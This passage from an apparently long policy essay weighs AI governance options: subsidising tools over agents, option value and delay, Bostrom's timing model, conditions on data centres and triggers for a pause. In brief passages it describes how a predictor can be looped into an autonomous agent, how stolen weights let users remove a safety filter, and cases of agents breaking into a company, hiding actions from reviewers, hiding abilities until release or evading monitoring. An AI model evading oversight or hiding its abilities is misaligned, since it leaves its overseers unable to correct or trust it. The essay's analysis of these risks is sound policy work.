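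The evidence on use is mixed. In Anthropic's data from 2025, businesses that connected Claude to their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of their use. People using the Claude app did so in about half of conversations in mid-2025 and in 45% that November. A study of ChatGPT that OpenAI published in September 2025 classified 49% of messages as requests for information or advice and 40% as requests to produce something.

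So individuals still want a lot of help that leaves the decisions to them, while businesses that automate a process mostly want to remove the person from it. Demand for agents may be strongest among the people who build them, given how much OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents. These figures only cover choices among the products available, so we can't tell from them what customers would have bought if companies had spent as much on tools as on agents.

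### How a tool becomes an agent

Even a strong market for tools might not stop people from building agents. Bengio's 2025 paper describes how somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A program prompts it to predict what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. The whole system then pursues the goal, even though the predictor has none. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in 2023, a programmer did something similar by publishing AutoGPT, which ran the model in a loop and let it use other software.

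AutoGPT worked badly, partly because small errors add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Companies have since trained models specifically for long tasks, so a ban on that training would probably make tools converted into agents less reliable. But a more capable predictor would make fewer errors even without that training, and nobody knows how much of the gap in reliability would remain.

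Bengio's team proposes using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers. That could work while one organisation controls the model, but if somebody steals or publishes the model's files, users can remove the filter. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to keep a very general and capable system from becoming autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do, which would also make them less useful.

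A law that favours tools therefore has to cover the surrounding software and the system's access to bank accounts, computers and laboratories, as well as the model. This would be much harder for inspectors to check than the size of a training run.

### How a temporary policy can have a permanent effect

The best formal case for redirection comes from environmental economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous, models an economy that can use a clean or a dirty technology. Researchers work on whichever promises more profit. They are attracted to the technology with the larger market, and to the more advanced one because they can build on better machines. But the less developed technology produces less, so its output sells at a higher price, which attracts researchers to it.

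Which force wins depends on how easily buyers can switch. The elasticity of substitution, ε, is the percentage by which relative use changes when relative prices change by 1%. Let C and D be the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies. If research is equally difficult in both, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is approximately

R = (1 + q) × (1 + t)^ε × (C / D)^k, where k = (1 − a) × (ε − 1).

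Here q is the subsidy rate for clean research, t is the tax rate on the dirty technology, and a is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, about one third. When R is below 1, researchers choose the dirty technology.

Suppose the clean technology is half as productive and ε is 4. Then k is 2, and R is 0.25 without policy. Everyone therefore works on the dirty technology and its lead grows, much as in Arthur's model. To raise R to 1, the government needs a 300% research subsidy, a 41% tax, or a combination such as a 100% subsidy and a 19% tax.

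With slightly more than that, researchers switch to clean technology. If they improve it by 7% a year, it catches up with the dirty technology in about ten years. The government can then end the policy, because clean research has become more profitable. The table shows what happens if the dirty technology improves by 7% a year while the government waits.

| Years of delay | Clean productivity, as a share of dirty | Research subsidy needed at the start, without a tax | Years until the policy can end |
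|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 300% | 10 |
| 5 | 36% | 690% | 15 |
| 10 | 25% | 1,450% | 20 |

The subsidy rate can fall as the gap closes. The economists recommend both instruments because a tax also reduces pollution immediately, while a subsidy acts only through research.

The result changes if the technologies are poorer substitutes. If ε is between 1 and about 1.5, a temporary subsidy still moves the researchers, but as progress makes the economy richer, the economy also keeps using more of the dirty technology. A lasting reduction in that use then requires a permanent policy. If ε is below 1, the technologies are complements and research flows to the one that lags behind.

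The car industry provides some evidence that development can be redirected. In a 2016 study of patents across 80 countries, Aghion and other economists found that carmakers facing higher fuel prices developed more electric and hybrid technology and less petrol-engine technology. Companies also tended to stay with whichever kind they had worked on before.

### Whether tools and agents are close enough substitutes

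Solar power replaced coal power as easily as it did partly because both produce the same electricity, at least while the sun shines. A tool and an agent can produce the same contract, but only the agent can do it at any hour without supervision. Nobody seems to have estimated the elasticity of substitution (ε) between tools and agents, and it probably varies a lot by task. The two may be close substitutes in medical diagnosis, where a doctor will talk to the patient anyway, but they are not when a company has a million customer emails to answer.

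Drago's two main arguments also rest on different assumptions about how tools relate to agents. His comparison with renewables works only if tools are good substitutes for agents. In his argument that automation will create demand for tools to cope with it, tools are more like complements. Both can be true of different products, but if tools mostly help people live with agents, a bigger market for tools won't reduce demand for agents.

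The model also assumes that each technology can keep improving. If Mechanize is right that human attention limits what a person with a tool can produce, tools would fall behind again after the subsidy ended. Tools and agents also share a lot of research. This makes a temporary policy cheaper to start, because tools inherit much of the progress already made on agents, but it also makes the effect less likely to last, because companies could switch back to agents quickly.

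The most important difference is that moving most research to clean energy solves most of the pollution problem, while one company that kept working on autonomous superintelligence could still create the danger even if most others stopped. Incentives can make that work slower and less profitable, but they can't replace a prohibition if the aim is that nobody does it. A temporary policy would probably shift many products towards tools, but the case that it would permanently end work on general agents is weak.

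### What American policy could change

Existing AI subsidies mostly reward computing capacity and don't distinguish tools from agents. The government could make that distinction in at least five ways.

| Lever | What the government could do | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buy specialised systems, or systems that leave decisions to officials | A larger and more certain market for tools | Private demand is much larger, and the armed forces also want agents |
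| Research grants | Pay for non-agentic AI and defensive software | Cheaper research on tools and protection | AI companies spend far more, and the results may help agents too |
| Liability | Make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems pay for harm even without negligence | A higher expected cost for agents | Courts usually act after the harm |
| Licensing | Require proof of control before companies train or release the riskiest systems | Delay or prohibition for agents that fail | Officials must define autonomy and test for it |
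| Public compute | Reserve government computers for projects that accept limits on autonomy | A chance for universities and nonprofits to train alternatives | Public machines are small next to private ones |

Government procurement can best redirect a technology's development when the technology is new and has few other buyers. In 1962 the American government bought essentially all the integrated circuits the country produced, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and most buyers were private. Government orders could similarly support an early market for software that repairs security flaws, but they would have less influence over AI agents, which already have plenty of customers.

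Grants and public computing are also too small. Federal agencies spend roughly $3 billion a year on AI research outside defence. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on computers that academics could share, and the National Science Foundation has since run a much smaller pilot. Such sums would be a lot of money for a project like LawZero, but they wouldn't make research on tools several times as profitable across the industry, as the invented example requires.

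Raising the cost of agents is likely to have a larger effect. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so that a developer would pay for harm even if it was not careless. Weak, narrow or passive systems would fall under ordinary liability rules. In the contract example, if liability raised the loss from each failure to $20,000, the agent's extra failures would cost $40 per contract, and paying a person $20 to check would be worthwhile again.

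Liability does much less to prevent catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage. Aguirre therefore also proposes personal liability for executives, court orders to stop dangerous work, and licensing. Licensing needs a good definition of human control, or companies will relabel their agents as human-controlled. For example, an employee who approves 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds to review each one, which gives them very little control.

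The levers also differ in who can use them. The president can change much of federal procurement and some grant priorities without new legislation, while a national licensing system needs Congress. Liability is mostly state law, so California or New York could act first, although the administration's lawyers might challenge their laws. Aguirre favours starting with liability because regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

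## Choosing policy when some steps are hard to undo

When a law takes years to pass, as the European Union's AI Act did, legislators have to start from guesses about the technology it will govern. If Congress waits for better evidence, companies will meanwhile have built more data centres, signed more contracts and gained more shareholders. Because of path dependence, acting early costs less. In Arthur's model, paying the first ten adopters cost far less than winning people back later. But a government knows least about what to pay for when it acts early.

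### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is obvious, the economy has come to depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

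*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that regulation has a much better record than the dilemma implies. Taken literally, the dilemma means that regulation always comes too early or too late. Regulators did make manufacturers clean up cars, though only after Americans had put millions of dirty ones on the road. Deaths from coal-fired power generation in the United States fell from an estimated 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as rules tightened. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers built several layers of protection into the equipment, which was easier because a few competent organisations ran most of it.

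Catching up works only if the damage is neither sudden nor permanent, as the article acknowledges. It also finds that technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities are the hardest to control. This describes AI well, although frontier training at least takes place at a few large sites.

Collingridge also proposed remedies. He advised governments to keep several technologies available, to prefer those whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to avoid depending on a few very large, capital-intensive units. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling say they think later writers have neglected these remedies.

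In his June essay, Amodei applies the dilemma to AI. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough to write good detailed rules, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws, which would produce evidence and leave other choices open. He thinks there is now enough evidence to require outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would save harsher measures for when AI looks less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, but prepare to introduce them quickly.

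His own estimates make this risky. He says Congress can take several years to act, and that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" may be only a year or two away. If he is right about both, a law Congress starts writing only once the danger is clear will arrive too late. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, conclude that governments should start building the capacity to act now, whether or not they are optimistic about AI.

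### What an open choice is worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed developments that destroy a natural area. A government that preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but it can't restore the valley after damming it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, the dam's expected benefits have to be higher than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require, even if the government doesn't mind risk.

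Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year, which now sells for $200. Next year the price is equally likely to rise to $300 or fall to $100, and it will then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year is worth $773, because the firm then builds only if the price has risen.

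Both building AGI and waiting to build it involve irreversible losses. If a company builds it, thieves may copy its files, hospitals and armies may come to depend on it, and people might never regain control of a superintelligence that escaped. If the country waits, some people will die of diseases that AGI could have cured. But the losses from waiting accumulate gradually, and a government can stop waiting, whereas the worst loss from building could come all at once. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is therefore usually a reason to wait, as long as waiting produces information and the country can resume.

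### A two-period example

Suppose a government decides today whether to build AGI, and everyone learns in the next period whether it is safe. The payoffs are invented:

- success is worth 10, or 8 if it comes a period late
- disaster costs 100
- not building is worth 0
- keeping the ability to stop costs 1, whatever happens

At a 20% chance of disaster, building with no ability to stop is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12.

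If building can be stopped and a warning always comes in time, building is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, compared with 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for waiting until the truth is known.

| Chance of disaster | Build, no ability to stop | Build, warning always in time | Wait for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 7.92 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 20% | −12 | 7 | 6.4 |

If the risk of disaster is 1%, the ability to stop makes no difference, because having it means giving up exactly as much as it saves. Once the risk exceeds about 2%, waiting is better than building without that ability. Many policy disputes are therefore about whether the risk is closer to 1% or to 20%.

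Warnings don't always come in time. If they do with probability w, building at 20% risk is worth

7 − 20 × (1 − w),

and below 97% reliability waiting is better. At 5% risk, 82% is enough. After a year in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company and reviewers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions, it would be hard to defend a figure of 97%.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that waiting always reveals the truth. Researchers may learn very little about dangerous systems without building more capable ones. Suppose instead that waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and that if it doesn't, the government builds anyway and keeps the ability to stop. At 20% risk, building at once is then the better choice if warnings are at least 89% reliable.

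Rivals matter even more. Suppose that while the United States waits, another country builds AGI with probability r and has no ability to stop. The United States gets nothing if that country succeeds but suffers fully from a disaster. Waiting is now worth

6.4 − 26.4 × r.

If American warnings are 90% reliable, building is worth 5, so waiting becomes the worse choice once r exceeds about 5%. This calculation assumes that an American AGI would keep the rival from building its own. If the rival would build one anyway, the United States does much less to prevent a disaster by hurrying.

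### How fast to adopt a risky technology

A country can also adopt AI in some industries before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology when

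yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that the danger, if it exists, becomes apparent, η is the chance that the industry can't switch back, and L is everything the industry would then lose in present and future years.

In their main example μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the product of the three is 0.5%. In an industry where a disaster would do damage worth twice the new technology's output, L depends on how fast that technology improves. At 2.6% a year, L is about 121 times the industry's yearly output, and the expected loss from adopting at the start is 61% of a year's output. At 3.8% a year, L is about 550 times yearly output, and the expected loss is 275% of a year's output.

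Better technology therefore justifies slower adoption, because it would also do more damage. Without a disaster, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, so more industries should adopt the technology over time. Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

These dates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so damage that grows at 3.8% a year loses only about 0.2% of its present value for each year it is delayed. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption, not slower. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology, and they advise caution in interpreting the results.

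The model fits AI in schools or power grids better than superintelligence because, in the model, damage grows with the number of industries that adopt AI. A single company could train a dangerous system even if the rest of the economy adopted AI very slowly. The paper is therefore a good argument for limits on where companies use AI, but a much weaker one for a cap on training.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxes that differ by industry, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk industries adopt freely while high-risk ones wait until a set date. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That is plausible for harms a company could afford to pay for.

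### The case against delay

Delay could also sacrifice a lot of economic growth. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. If AGI added 1.8 points, getting it a year late would leave national income about 1.8% lower in every later year, or roughly $540 billion a year at the economy's present size. Counting output alone, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing all future output by more than 1.8 percentage points.

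Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case for speed, based on lives. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could lower death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

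(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is

t = (1 / r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The table applies the formula to several cases.

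| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

In the top-left cases, it is best to launch immediately because waiting barely improves safety while people keep dying. Bostrom also tries versions with discounting, better quality of life and aversion to risk, and most of the best delays remain short.

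But the death rate in the basic model is much too high for short delays. A constant rate of 1/40 implies about 200 million deaths a year, while the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left will not die in the next five. Using 0.76% in the formula raises the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less after allowing for the population's ageing. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. The case for speed still holds when the risk is low or safety research achieves nothing, but it is much weaker in intermediate cases.

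The calculation also counts only people who are alive now. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival, but set that analysis aside. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile from that standpoint if they make extinction less likely. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom's paper supports "abhorrent".

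Bostrom's advice is more cautious than his 97% figure suggests. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after an AGI-capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. He would therefore move quickly to that point, then pause for some months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment. Test results would determine the length of the pause. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

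This plan requires that having a system and deploying it be clearly separate steps. AI companies already use their best models for their own research before release, so a dangerous system could be designing its successor during the pause. Thieves would also have the strongest reason to steal the system during that time.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early could discredit later ones, and one that exempts national security could push the work into secret military projects. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding it should. He thinks the least harmful kind is one where a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that such leads are only a few months long.

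### Conditions attached to infrastructure

Governments can attach conditions to what data-centre developers want from them, and so gain some control over AI without stopping anything. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate what several of these benefits are worth to the owner of a 100-megawatt site over its lifetime.

| What the owner would lose | Cost |
|---|---|
| One year, through delay | $543 million |
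| Six months | $353 million |
| Typical state tax relief | $338 million |
| Three months | $178 million |
| The immediate federal write-off for equipment | $61 million |

Speed is the most valuable thing a government can offer, and it can cost taxpayers very little. A new site of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month, so a condition that took 1% of revenue would cost at most about $290 million over the model's 12 years. The owner should accept it in return for permits and power six months sooner.

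Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest faster reviews for developers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. Omaar and Pasricha (2026), in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, oppose bans and caps on data centres, but even they would reserve favourable grid connections for sites that control sudden swings in their power use. None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models. A government could attach safety conditions to the same benefits, requiring owners to register their chips, report large training runs, admit inspectors and show that they can shut down a training cluster without cutting off hospitals and other customers.

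This works only while the developer still needs something from officials, who have much less to offer once the site is finished. A state can still revise tax relief for replacement servers, unless it has promised the exemption for decades, as Virginia has to some investors. The government also has to deliver the speed it promises. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay drops the United States from near the top of ten countries to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Because the conditions apply to buildings, a company could avoid them by training models at older sites or abroad, unless a separate law covered the models themselves.

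### Five policies compared

The table compares five policies by what each would make harder to reverse. A government could combine several of them.

| Policy | What becomes harder to reverse | Best argument | Main failure | Evidence that should change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster building | Debts, dependence on AI and possibly AGI itself | Earlier cures and growth, and a longer lead over China | No time to act on a warning | Models that escape controls or hide what they do in independent tests |
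| Building under conditions | The build-out, though officials gain information and control | Companies will accept a lot in return for speed | Paperwork that misses the dangerous models | Inspectors who can't tell what the chips are doing, or work moving to exempt sites |
| Preparing the means to pause | Very little, apart from some new government powers | Useful whether or not a pause proves necessary | Nobody uses it in time | Signs that warnings would come too late, or years of reliable safety results |
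| Moratorium | Deaths and lost growth during the delay, and the loss of skilled teams | Nobody can undo a disaster with superintelligence | Rivals continue, or the wait teaches nothing | Proven safety methods, or a rival that carries on |
| Redirection | Skills, standards and markets built around tools | Many of AI's benefits without autonomous general systems | Users turn tools into agents | Tools that lose their customers when support ends, or that users easily make autonomous |

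In the two-period example, building faster with no ability to stop is the best choice only if the chance of disaster is below about 2%. Between 1% and 2%, whether it is best also depends on how often warnings fail. People who put the risk that low, including many who regard AI as an ordinary technology, can reasonably support this policy. Someone who puts the risk at even 5% would need a different reason to support it, such as near certainty that a rival will build AGI first or a belief that success is worth far more than the example assumes.

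The case for doing this first is strongest for preparing to pause. In the example, preparation is worthwhile if the chance of disaster multiplied by the reliability of the warning exceeds 1%. At 20% risk, it is worthwhile even if the warning works only one time in ten, though building might still be a mistake. The government would need legal authority, trained inspectors, a register of chips and draft terms with China, and it could get some of this by placing conditions on new data centres. A system for monitoring computers could outlast its purpose, so Congress should limit what officials may collect and require regular renewal.

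The choice between continuing and a moratorium then depends mainly on how reliable warnings are and whether China would also stop, and the country doesn't yet have the evidence to settle either question. If tests showed that a dangerous model could hide its abilities until after release, the ability to stop would be much less useful and the case for a moratorium would be stronger. If American companies halted and Chinese ones kept advancing, a moratorium would become much less useful as the American lead ran out.

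Redirecting money to specialised medical AI would be useful whether the country adopted a moratorium or decided to go ahead with AGI. Bostrom points out that if people expected death rates from ageing to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would be about as bad for them as a wait of less than ten years is now. Specialised medical AI might bring some of that improvement without AGI.

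A way to pause AI development is useful only if the government is willing to use it, and pressure from investors and rivals not to pause will be strongest when a dangerous model looks most valuable. Congress could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would trigger a pause. For example, a law could halt training of more capable models for 90 days if independent testers found that a model had evaded its developer's monitoring, with the halt expiring unless Congress renewed it. Automatic expiry would make the halt less likely to become permanent through neglect, but it would give companies a strong reason to dispute the test and wait out the 90 days.
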